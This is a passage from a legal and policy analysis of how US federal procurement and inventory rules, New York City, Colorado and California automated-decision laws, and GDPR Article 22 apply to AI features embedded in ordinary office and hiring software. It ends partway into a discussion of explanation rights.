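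A summary button in a word processor fits both halves of this definition, since it is AI inside another system and inside a common product. The exclusion applies because Congress wrote it as an exception. But the definition leaves unclear what makes a product common, and whether a word processor stays excluded as AI takes over more of its functions. Congress passed the act at the end of 2022, when AI in a word processor mostly meant help with spelling and grammar.

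Memorandum M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), supplies a test for agencies that are buying software. They have to consider two questions:

1. Is the product widely available to the public for commercial use, or is it specialised or customised for the agency?
2. Does the product have substantial purposes other than AI, or is AI a primary purpose?

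Here is how the test might apply to an office suite as its AI grows:

| What the agency buys | Widely available? | Substantial non-AI purposes? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite that corrects spelling and suggests text | Yes | Yes | Excluded |
| Same suite, now sold mainly on its built-in assistant | Yes | Yes, but AI may also be a primary purpose | Uncertain |
| The assistant as a separate paid add-on | Yes | Hardly any | Covered |
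| Suite customised for the agency | No | Yes | Probably covered |

The first row is close to OMB's example of an excluded product. The suite in the second row is as widely available as before, and staff still use it to type letters and add up columns. OMB treats substantial non-AI purposes and a primary AI purpose as opposites, but this suite has both.

The test doesn't mention advertising, so how a product is advertised doesn't determine whether it is covered. OMB's example of a covered product is word-processing software "primarily used for its AI functionality", which suggests that coverage depends on the buyer. An agency whose staff mainly type could treat the software as excluded, but an agency that bought it for the AI assistant could not. Coverage also depends on how the vendor sells the assistant. An assistant sold separately is covered, but if the vendor adds it to the basic subscription,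 it may become part of an excluded product.

The test also depends on a purchase. M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025 and to later renewals of older contracts. If a vendor adds an AI assistant halfway through a contract, the agency may have no reason to apply the test until renewal. This is a realistic concern because *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that companies had sometimes introduced AI capabilities when agencies had no specific requirement for AI.

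### Rules for the function

A second memorandum governs how agencies use AI once they have it. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) applies to "system functionality that implements or is reliant on AI" and not to the whole information system around it. An agency can therefore assess the AI summary button in a calendar program without assessing the rest of the program.

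M-25-21 is better read as applying when agency staff use the AI in a word processor, such as the summary button, even if the agency can buy the word processor without following M-25-22. M-25-21 repeats the exclusion for common products in its definition of "AI system", but its scope clause and strictest rules refer to "AI", a separate term without that exclusion.

OMB's definition of AI also covers simple statistical models more clearly than the EU's does. It excludes software that follows only human-defined rules, but no system is "too simple to qualify" because of its model type or small number of parameters. A system that calculates credit scores by logistic regression would probably count.

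### Twenty uses that agencies only certify

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) says it is "impracticable to require individualized reporting" for every use of off-the-shelf AI. But OMB concluded that the law doesn't let agencies omit these uses altogether, so it divided the inventory into two kinds of reporting.

Most uses need an individual entry, whether the AI stands alone or is embedded in something else. An entry has up to 23 fields, including the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, its vendor and the data behind it. A deployed high-impact use has up to nine more, including testing, monitoring and appeals. Agencies that are unsure whether to report a use should include it.

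For 20 common uses, an agency can instead certify once that it has them, no matter how many offices are involved. These uses include sorting emails, drafting documents, summarising long reports, generating code and unlocking phones by face recognition. They also include AI tools in word processors and AI route planning on maps, so the inventory does cover both products that Congress named as exceptions, though in much less detail. If any of the 20 uses is high-impact, the agency still has to report it individually.

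The form for these common uses is very short. *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), from OSHRC, the commission that hears disputes over workplace safety penalties, shows a yes-or-no answer for each use, a product name and a rough number of licences or users. The commission answered yes to five of the 20 uses. For AI tools in word processors, it named "Microsoft 365 apps" and reported 1 to 100 licences or users.

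The US International Trade Commission (USITC), which handles trade disputes, reported no covered AI except off-the-shelf products. USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists 11 common uses and names Microsoft 365 Copilot for nine of them. Individual entries, with 23 fields each, would have required up to 253 answers, while the short form required 33. The short form saves a small agency meaningful work, and readers would learn little from a full entry on a tool that books hotels.

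But the entry for summarising lengthy reports gives only Copilot and "1-100". That could mean one press officer condensing newspaper articles or dozens of staff condensing the evidence in trade cases. The form has no field for what the summaries are used for.

### What the totals count

The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 individual uses, and agencies classed 445 of them (12.3%) as high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilt the inventory from OMB's data file, reached the same two counts. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* counted 102 uses that involve a version of Microsoft's Copilot. AI Analytics published no Copilot count to compare with that figure.

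The 3,611 entries leave out uses that agencies only certified, such as the Trade Commission's nine, so Copilot's share of federal AI use can't be assumed to be under 3%. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes an OMB official who said that over three-quarters of the large agencies had each given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot, such as Copilot, ChatGPT or Gemini, which comes to at least 180,000 people. The headline total therefore mostly leaves out the most widespread kind of AI in the government.

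Government Executive reports that the inventory grew 105% from 1,757 uses in 2024, while FedScoop puts the growth at nearly 70%. *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (Smith, 2026) gives a 2024 total of 2,133, which fits the lower figure. Some of the growth also comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed how it reports, with no major change in actual use.

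### What the auditors found

GAO has found serious gaps in the inventories. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined 20 large agencies that had reported about 1,200 AI uses in total. Only five had given full information on every use. The other 15 had submitted inventories with gaps or errors, such as not stating whether a system was still in planning or already running. Two agencies had listed things they later decided were not AI.

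According to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, the Small Business Administration published no AI inventory for 2021 to 2024. It published its first in March 2026, listing seven uses.

The inventories have improved since 2023. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that the number of AI uses in 11 agencies' inventories rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and that generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. GAO judged the data reliable enough for a general overview. In 2024 it still found gaps in the Department of Homeland Security's inventory, but EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the department's January 2026 version contained the required information.

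However, these audits are weak evidence that the inventories include all embedded AI. The auditors mostly compared agencies' entries with the reporting rules and looked for duplicates and missing entries. Those checks can find a blank field or an absent inventory, but not an AI feature that nobody at the agency noticed, because there is no entry to check. The inventory requirement also exempts the Department of Defense, the largest department. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on that department, gives a count of 378 uses in February.

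### A benefits officer and a summary button

Suppose a federal officer is deciding whether a man with a back injury should keep his disability payments. His file is 300 pages long. The officer clicks the summary button in the office suite, reads the one-page summary and stops the payments. The summary left out a specialist's letter on page 212 explaining why the man still couldn't work.

An agency that sees a use of AI only as summarising a lengthy report can certify it with a yes, a product name and a number of users. The stricter rules apply only if the use is high-impact. OMB defines high-impact AI as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as someone's rights, safety or access to government services. It presumes that using AI for decisions on continued eligibility for benefits is high-impact, and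 a high-impact use remains so even with human oversight.

On paper, then, the rules cover this officer, who relied on the summary and hardly looked at the file. They fit this case better than the EU AI Act fits the retailer's CVs, because they apply according to what the agency does with the output. The vendor can't avoid them by declaring that its assistant isn't for benefits decisions. Agencies do sometimes classify a summariser as high-impact, as the Department of Veterans Affairs did with a use called "Summarization of Clinical Data".

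A colleague who uses the same button to find the right pages, and then reads them, is probably outside the category. M-25-21 acknowledges that AI can be part of the process without being a principal basis for the decision. The classification can therefore differ between employees, and it may change for the same employee if they are too busy to read the pages.

The wording of the test is disputed. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the last two inventories. Of those that agencies had called rights- or safety-impacting under the previous administration's rules, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. For over half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI wasn't "the principal basis" for a decision. But the wording in M-25-21 is "a" principal basis, which allows for several, so a summary and the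 officer's own reading could both qualify. OMB added to the confusion by giving the definition as "the primary basis" in a footnote to M-25-22.

Agencies also reported 110 uses that belong to a presumed high-impact category but that they judged not to be high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the test is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, would ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which is easier to determine. That question would certainly cover the benefits officer, but it would also cover the colleague who used the summary as an index, and perhaps anyone who let AI tidy the wording of a decision letter. Agencies would therefore lose much of the time that the short form saves them.

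Even with a perfect definition, the agency wouldn't know that the officer had clicked the button. If an official decides that a use isn't high-impact, even though it falls in a category presumed to be high-impact, they must explain the decision in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. But that duty only helps once somebody has recognised the summary as a use of AI in benefits work, and the officer who clicked the button may think of it as part of the word processor.

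If a supervisor does notice, the agency must test the function, assess its impact, monitor it, train staff, and offer human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Otherwise, it must stop using the function for these decisions. The agency can skip most of these steps for a small pilot, and its chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

The exclusion in M-25-22 makes these duties harder to perform. The later part of that memorandum, reproduced in AGORA's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), requires contracts for AI systems to let the agency evaluate the product regularly, and directs agencies to get enough information from vendors for an impact assessment. An agency that bought its office suite as a common commercial product may have neither the right to evaluate it nor that information. It can still test the summary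 button from outside, for example by running it on old files and checking what it omits. M-25-21 permits such testing where an agency lacks access to the model. A test like this might have exposed the missing letter, but the agency could not explain the omission and would have no contractual right to an explanation from the vendor.

Records of safeguards are incomplete even for the uses that agencies have identified. Brookings found that over 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on managing risk. AI Analytics found that each safeguard field was blank for about 71% of all 445, and that only 16 uses had an established appeal process. Brookings' figure is fairer because OMB requires these answers only for fully deployed uses. A blank field doesn't prove that an agency skipped the work. But the man with the back injury can't enforce the safeguards, because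 M-25-21 creates no rights for the public. He would have to use the ordinary appeal against the decision, probably without knowing that a summary had played a part.

OMB could improve the short form by adding a question that asks, for each of the 20 common uses, whether staff apply the tool to files about benefits, hiring, law enforcement or other presumed high-impact matters. The chief AI officer could use the answers to decide which offices to visit, though a yes would not make the use high-impact. Most agencies could answer no for hotel bookings and face-unlocked phones in a few minutes.

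Agencies can also control which AI features their staff can use. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, treats generative features in office suites as a separate category of AI. *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025) describes how the agency enables these features with its own guardrails, sends every AI request to an oversight committee and requires offices to re-register their uses each year. A benefits agency could adopt similar controls and keep the summary button off for staff who decide claims until it has tested the button on old files. Most retailers could not run such a committee, but their office software administrators may well be able to switch off a feature.

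## New York City, Colorado and California: rules for automated decisions

US federal agencies must apply their strictest AI rules when an output is "a principal basis" for a decision about someone. New York City, Colorado and California have written similar tests for private companies. If a vendor adds a candidate score to a recruitment program, the employer has no duties under any of the three tests until the score plays a large enough part in a decision about a person. The threshold differs among the three jurisdictions.

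This approach suits embedded AI because it matters little whether the score comes from a separate product or a feature of an office suite. But the law then depends on what happens inside the employer's office, which outsiders seldom see.

New York City's rules have applied since July 2023. The main duties in Colorado and California start on 1 January 2027, so only New York City has an enforcement record.

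### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools" that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

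The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. In one of the city's examples, the tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%). Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.98. As a rule of thumb, US discrimination regulators look more closely at ratios below 0.8.

Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum impact ratio. In another of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, although it might well breach discrimination law.

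The city's definition of the technology covers only predictions and classifications where a computer at least partly works out which inputs matter and how much, in order to improve accuracy. A score from logistic regression probably qualifies, but a fixed-rule filter that rejects everyone without a driving licence does not. The law also excludes tools such as spreadsheets, calculators and databases, but only where they neither support a decision nor materially affect people.

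### One factor among several

Local Law 144 applies only if the employer uses the tool's output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, gave this phrase three alternative meanings in its final rules:

1. The employer relies solely on the output and considers nothing else.
2. The employer considers several criteria and gives the output more weight than any other.
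3. The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

An employer can avoid the second meaning by giving another criterion the same weight as the score. Here is an invented example with marks out of ten:

| | Tool's score (40%) | Manager's rating (40%) | Skills test (20%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 9 | 6 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Applicant B | 3 | 7 | 7 | 5.4 |

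Applicant B does better with the manager and on the skills test, but A wins because of the tool's score. Local Law 144 still doesn't apply, because the score has no more weight than the manager's rating. The manager gives everyone a 6 or a 7, while the tool's scores vary widely, so the tool has much more influence than the percentages suggest.

Most recruiters probably don't assign percentages to the factors they consider. Someone who glances at a match score and then reads the CV would struggle to say which counted for more, and the employer can describe the score as one factor among several. *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of the law, points out that two employers can use the same model but have different legal duties because they describe their hiring processes differently.

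The description doesn't always work. Some employers in the study told applicants that they didn't rely solely on automated tools, which rules out only the first of the three meanings. The city's rules also cover screening before anyone decides whom to hire. If the retailer's HR officer asks the assistant for the ten best of ninety CVs and never opens the other eighty, the assistant's choice is the only factor for those eighty applicants, however carefully the officer reads the ten.

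### What job seekers could find

*Null Compliance* tested the law from an applicant's position. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for bias audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the material and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

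| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. Most employers in the sample had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent by email, which the law allows.

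These low numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool is only one factor among several. It may also never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have an unfavourable audit it prefers not to publish. The study calls this situation "null compliance", in which researchers can't count the employers that don't comply because they can't tell which employers the law covers. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

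The audits that employers published looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fail that test, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Employers may have a financial reason to withhold bad results. Fines under Local Law 144 come to at most $547,500 a year for one violation a day, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

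The law may also have changed behaviour in ways that left no public record. One employer told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had refrained from using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports the same caution among other employers. Outsiders can't tell an employer that avoids the tools from one that hides its use of them.

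### The audit of the city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report on how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller found the city's system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city relied mainly on complaints, but when the auditors called its 311 information line pretending to have problems with hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the city told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, says the auditors made 12 test calls and the city received two genuine complaints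 in two years.

In testimony to the city council, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection described an "education-first" approach and said it had received few complaints. The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because the employers most likely to be breaking the law are the ones that haven't told applicants about their tools.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies with published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company posted the results. The department had not followed its own investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

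All 32 companies had identified themselves by publishing an audit, so even a perfect review of them would miss every employer that had avoided the law by how it described its use of hiring tools. The Comptroller's staff looked for others by searching federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that sold or used hiring tools. They concluded that the city was allowed to look for breaches without waiting for a complaint but rarely did. *Null Compliance* had interpreted the law as giving the department no such power.

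The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult technical experts, monitor annual audits and ask employers for interviews and demonstrations of their tools. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

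DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement as a result. Demonstrations should help when an employer says a score is one factor among several, because an inspector could watch a recruiter use the score. But the city plans to demand demonstrations mostly in response to complaints, and the audit gives little reason to expect many.

### Colorado's first law and its replacement

Colorado's legislature passed a much broader law in 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems in employment, lending, housing, insurance, health care and other fields. A system was high-risk if it made an important decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one, meaning its output helped with the decision and could alter the outcome. Companies had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and most deployers had to assess their systems' impact.

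Colorado's 2024 law excluded ordinary software such as spell-checkers, calculators, databases and spreadsheets, unless it became a substantial factor in an important decision. This was a sensible way to treat software with many uses, because the law could cover a spreadsheet that ranks job applicants without covering one that adds up a shop's takings.

The law never took effect. Lawmakers postponed it from February to June 2026, as Lowenstein Sandler recounts. Companies criticised it heavily, and x.AI, which makes the Grok chatbot, challenged it in court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Lawmakers introduced a replacement on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

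The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that x.AI's lawsuit could delay it.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems | Any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output for a decision about someone |
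| Part in the decision | Output is capable of altering the outcome | Output is more than a trivial factor and does affect the outcome |
| Ordinary software | Excluded unless it is a substantial factor | Mostly excluded outright; spreadsheets only if they need human analysis and contain no machine learning |
| Main duties | Prevent discrimination, assess impact | Give notice, explain bad outcomes, offer human review |

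Colorado dropped the term "AI system" and so avoided the European argument over whether logistic regression counts as one. A credit score is a computed output whether it comes from a neural network or from a formula whose weights a person chose.

Under the new test, the output must "materially influence" the decision. This includes ranking, scoring and recommending, and excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses". The law firm ZwillGen stresses that the output must now actually affect the outcome. That makes breaches harder to prove, because an official could show from a hiring program's design that its score could change a shortlist, but has to examine particular decisions to show that it did.

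The list of ordinary software excluded from the law has improved in one respect, since lawmakers kept spreadsheets that contain an AI assistant within the law. It has become worse in another, since it now excludes databases unconditionally. An employer could argue that a database that automatically removes applicants below a certain score is still a database and therefore exempt. This argument would have failed under the 2024 law.

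### The office assistant in Colorado

Suppose the retailer opens a shop in Denver, and its HR officer again asks the office assistant for the ten best CVs. The 2026 law excludes a tool used solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. Choosing ten applicants goes further than that, so this exclusion doesn't apply.

A second, more troublesome exclusion covers technology that communicates with consumers in ordinary language, provided that nobody markets or intends it for important decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. The Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026) had proposed similar wording. The obvious example is a chatbot on a company's website, but the law's definition of consumers includes employees, so an AI assistant in office software might qualify too. The software company could then exempt the assistant by adding a sentence to its terms, as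 it can in the EU.

However, the enacted text requires that the technology not be "intended by a person" to be used in such a decision. The Work Group's draft did not include the words "by a person". If "a person" includes an HR officer who asks for the ten best applicants, the exclusion ends when the officer makes that request, because the officer intends to use the answer. This reading fits better with the rest of the law, which regulates a tool according to how a business uses it.

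The retailer would then have a deployer's duties. It would have to post a notice that it uses such technology and, within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, describe the assistant's role in the decision. The applicant could ask the retailer to correct wrong personal data and to have a trained person reconsider the decision, as far as this is "commercially reasonable". The retailer would also have to keep records for three years.

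These duties are far more realistic for a shop than a provider's duties under the EU AI Act. Colorado doesn't treat a business as a developer merely because it builds something for internal use, so even a shared "Shortlist" prompt wouldn't make the retailer responsible for documenting the assistant.

The software company has no obligations to the retailer under the new law if it never marketed, configured or licensed the assistant for hiring. The retailer has to tell a rejected applicant about the categories and sources of data only as far as the developer has supplied the necessary information. The applicant would therefore learn that an assistant picked the shortlist, but might learn very little about how it did so.

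The law also requires a vendor that does sell its program for hiring to tell every employer, within a reasonable time, about updates likely to affect the program's results, such as a new scoring model. The vendor can use public release notes only if it also alerts each customer directly. Employers then don't have to work out from changed shortlists that the program is different. But the notice can come after the update, so an employer may learn of the change after it has rejected people.

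Only the state's Attorney General can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation that the Attorney General thinks can be fixed. The legislature gave the Attorney General's department $46,190 for the work in its first budget year, assuming that it would need 0.4 of a full-time job, or two days a week, to cover employers, lenders, landlords and insurers across Colorado.

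### California's test of human involvement

California instead regulated automated decisions through its privacy law. The California Privacy Protection Agency announced in September 2025 that the state had approved rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" (*California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025). The rules apply when a business uses this technology for a significant decision, for example about a job, a loan, housing, education or health care. The business must assess the risks, give people notice beforehand, let them opt out in many cases, and answer their questions about how it used the technology.

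The definition covers technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. Under the rule quoted in Faegre Drinker (2025), a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

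The rules therefore do not apply to an employer if a competent person really reviews each case, however much weight that person gives the score. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, human involvement does not by itself change whether a system is high-risk.

The California Privacy Protection Agency had begun with a much wider test. Its early *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" human decisions. The draft excluded spreadsheets, calculators and databases only if they did not replace or substantially facilitate a decision. As an example of a use it would have covered, it described a business that uses spreadsheet formulas to determine which employees to dismiss.

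The final text keeps a narrower version of this condition. National Law Review explains that a spreadsheet is excluded as long as it does not replace human decision-making. Businesses asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to drop the condition and exclude calculators and spreadsheets however people used them. The agency refused in its published replies to comments, *FSOR Appendix B*, because companies could then use a listed tool to get around the rules. It also refused to exclude "search term software", which recruiters use to narrow a pool of applicants, because a search could reject people without anyone looking at them.

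The agency also removed a definition of artificial intelligence from the draft. One commenter feared that companies would now claim their software was AI and therefore exempt. The agency answered that the rules cover any technology that makes the decision, including AI. This seems right, and it makes California's conditional exclusion a good model for embedded AI. The legal status of the retailer's spreadsheet depends on whether somebody lets it make a decision, so nobody has to classify it when it arrives or when an update adds an assistant.

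### One built-in score under three tests

Suppose the retailer recruits in New York City, Denver and Los Angeles through one online platform. An update adds a "match score" from 0 to 100 next to every applicant's name. The vendor trained the scoring model on past hiring decisions and sells the platform for recruitment. The table shows when the retailer's use of the score would trigger the main duties in each place, once the rules in Colorado and California apply.

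| What the retailer does | New York City | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone below 60 automatically | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sorts applicants by score and opens only the top 20 | Yes | Yes | Probably, for those nobody opened |
| Reads every application and gives the score the same weight as experience | No | Yes, if the score affects the outcome | No, if the review is genuine |
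| Displays the score but gives it no weight | No | No | No |

The automatic rejection is the easy case, because the score is the only factor and no person is involved.

The recruiter sorted the list by score and stopped after opening twenty files, so the score alone kept the 21st applicant from being read. Sorting looks more like ordinary office work, and the recruiter may feel that a person made every choice. In California, the retailer might argue that the recruiter was involved by deciding when to stop. That argument should fail, because the recruiter did not analyse any information about the applicants further down.

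The jurisdictions treat the third use differently. If a recruiter reads 50 applications carefully and gives the score the same weight as experience, the equal weighting avoids New York's rule and the careful reading avoids California's. Neither is enough to avoid Colorado's. If a high score moved one applicant ahead of another with slightly more experience, the retailer has to explain the score's role to the rejected applicant. ZwillGen notes that Colorado has no general exemption for human review, but thinks a company might still argue that a score had no material influence if someone examined every case independently.

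In the last row, the score has no legal effect, which is sensible if the recruiter ignores it. But people find it hard to ignore a number beside a name, and the retailer may not know whether its staff ignore the score. If the platform allows it, switching the score off would be safer than telling staff not to look at it.

If the score came from fixed rules, such as ten points for each year worked in a shop, New York's law would no longer apply to any of the four uses, because no computer set the points. Colorado and California would treat the score much as before. A retailer could therefore avoid New York's rules by replacing a trained model with a crude formula that nobody has tested for bias.

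### The case for narrow triggers

Business groups argue that a broad test would cover nearly every program used in management. Companies told the California agency that its definition still covered tools in use for decades, including software that tracks safety records or works out who qualifies for a routine bonus. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, wanted the duties to apply only to significant decisions made without human involvement, so that regulators would concentrate on cases where nobody can catch the machine's mistakes.

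A test based on human involvement has considerable advantages. The retailer could reasonably use a program to calculate holiday pay without sending legal notices. The test also gives employers a reason to train a reviewer and let that person disagree with the software, which might help applicants more than a notice would. A small employer can understand "have somebody competent read the application" without hiring a lawyer to measure the software's influence.

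But limiting the law to important decisions solves most of the holiday-pay problem. Colorado also excludes routine scheduling, workflow management and narrow procedural tasks. The remaining disagreement is about scores that help determine who gets a job or a loan. The age of the software is a poor reason to exclude these scores, given that companies have also used credit scores for decades.

### The case against them

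Civil-rights groups object that a tool can still influence a decision when a human is involved. When the California agency replaced "substantially facilitate" with "substantially replace", several commenters warned that people tend to rely too much on automated advice, often lack the expertise to question it, and have failed to prevent bias in the past. Some compared the change with New York's law, which they believed companies were already avoiding in this way. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog complained that California had narrowed its rules to reduce costs for business, although voters had approved a law giving the agency broad authority.

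CDT (2022), the Center for Democracy & Technology, had raised a similar objection in New York. The city council had written "substantially assist or replace", and a score can substantially assist an employer without being its most important criterion. The department's rules effectively narrowed "assist" to something close to "decide". CDT was commenting on an earlier draft of the rules, but its criticism still applies to the final version.

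The California agency answered that a business can't exempt itself just by naming a person as the decision-maker. That person has to analyse the output and the other relevant information. Suppose an HR officer approves 300 of the platform's recommendations in two and a half hours, or one every 30 seconds. That is too little time for the analysis, so under the agency's reading the officer isn't providing human involvement, and the rules apply.

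That is a good answer to the objection about the wording, but it doesn't settle how anyone would find out. The platform may record how long each application was open, but the applicant sees only the rejection. New York's experience suggests that employers will resolve doubts in their own favor and that few people will be able to complain. California's test at least depends on observable things, such as whether the reviewer opened the file, while New York's depends on how much weight someone gave a score.

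Colorado's test comes closest to what matters to the applicant, which is whether the score changed the result. It is also the hardest to apply to a single decision, because nobody can see what the recruiter would have done without the score. The retailer could get a fair idea by hiding the scores on 50 old applications and asking another recruiter to pick ten. If the second recruiter's choices were repeatedly very different from the original recruiter's, the score would be a likely explanation, though recruiters can also disagree for their own reasons. Running the same test with the scores visible would help to separate the score's effect from ordinary disagreement.

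Few employers will do this unless a law gives them a reason to. Colorado's Attorney General may issue rules on "materially influence", including presumptions and objective indicators. It would be useful to presume that a score materially influenced a decision if the recruiter saw it before reading the application, unless the employer can show otherwise. The employer, the only party that can get the evidence, would then have to produce it. A vendor could help its customers avoid the presumption by hiding the score until the recruiter has recorded an opinion.

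## General laws applied to software makers: data protection, discrimination and liability

Some laws applied to the retailer's shortlist long before lawmakers wrote any statute on automated decisions. Discrimination law forbids an employer to screen out older applicants, whether it uses a match score, a spreadsheet or a manual check of birth dates. Data protection law limits automated decisions about people, and product liability law makes manufacturers pay for the harm that defective goods cause. None of these laws depends on a definition of AI. If they can deal with AI inside ordinary software, lawmakers could avoid much of the argument over what counts as an AI system.

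### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

The word "solely" seems to let a lender avoid the rule by buying a credit score from another company and having an employee sign the refusal. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, relied on this split between scoring and deciding after a bank refused someone a loan. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that any harm came from the independent decision of whoever used the score.

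The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies two arguments behind this. First, the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Second, there would have been a gap in protection if the score hadn't counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would have had no decision to explain and the bank didn't know how the score was calculated.

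The credit agency, and not just the lender, must therefore comply with Article 22, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* adds that this holds even if bank staff took part in the decision, since they followed the score nearly every time.

Suppose a bank receives 200 loan applications with low scores. If it refuses 194 of them (97%), the case looks like SCHUFA's. If it refuses 110 (55%), something other than the score is settling nearly half of the cases, and the score itself probably doesn't count as the decision. The Court set no percentage, so national courts will have to decide the cases in between. They can work from the bank's files, without finding out how carefully an employee read each application.

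The same reasoning should apply to a recruitment platform's match score if an employer nearly always follows it. But the vendor may not be in the same position as SCHUFA, because Article 22 binds the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the personal data. SCHUFA is a controller because it keeps its own files and sells scores to many lenders. A platform or office assistant usually handles CVs on the employer's instructions, which makes its supplier a "processor". For the ninety CVs, the duty would then fall on the retailer, whose HR officer never opened the eighty that the assistant left out. The retailer couldn't escape that duty by pointing to the assistant's terms of service, because Article 22 applies regardless of what the software company intended.

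The Court did not ban credit scores in SCHUFA. It left it to the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law contained a valid exception for them.

### An explanation the applicant can use

People subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that SCHUFA did not settle how much a company has to tell them. The answer came from a case in Austria, where a mobile phone operator turned down a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

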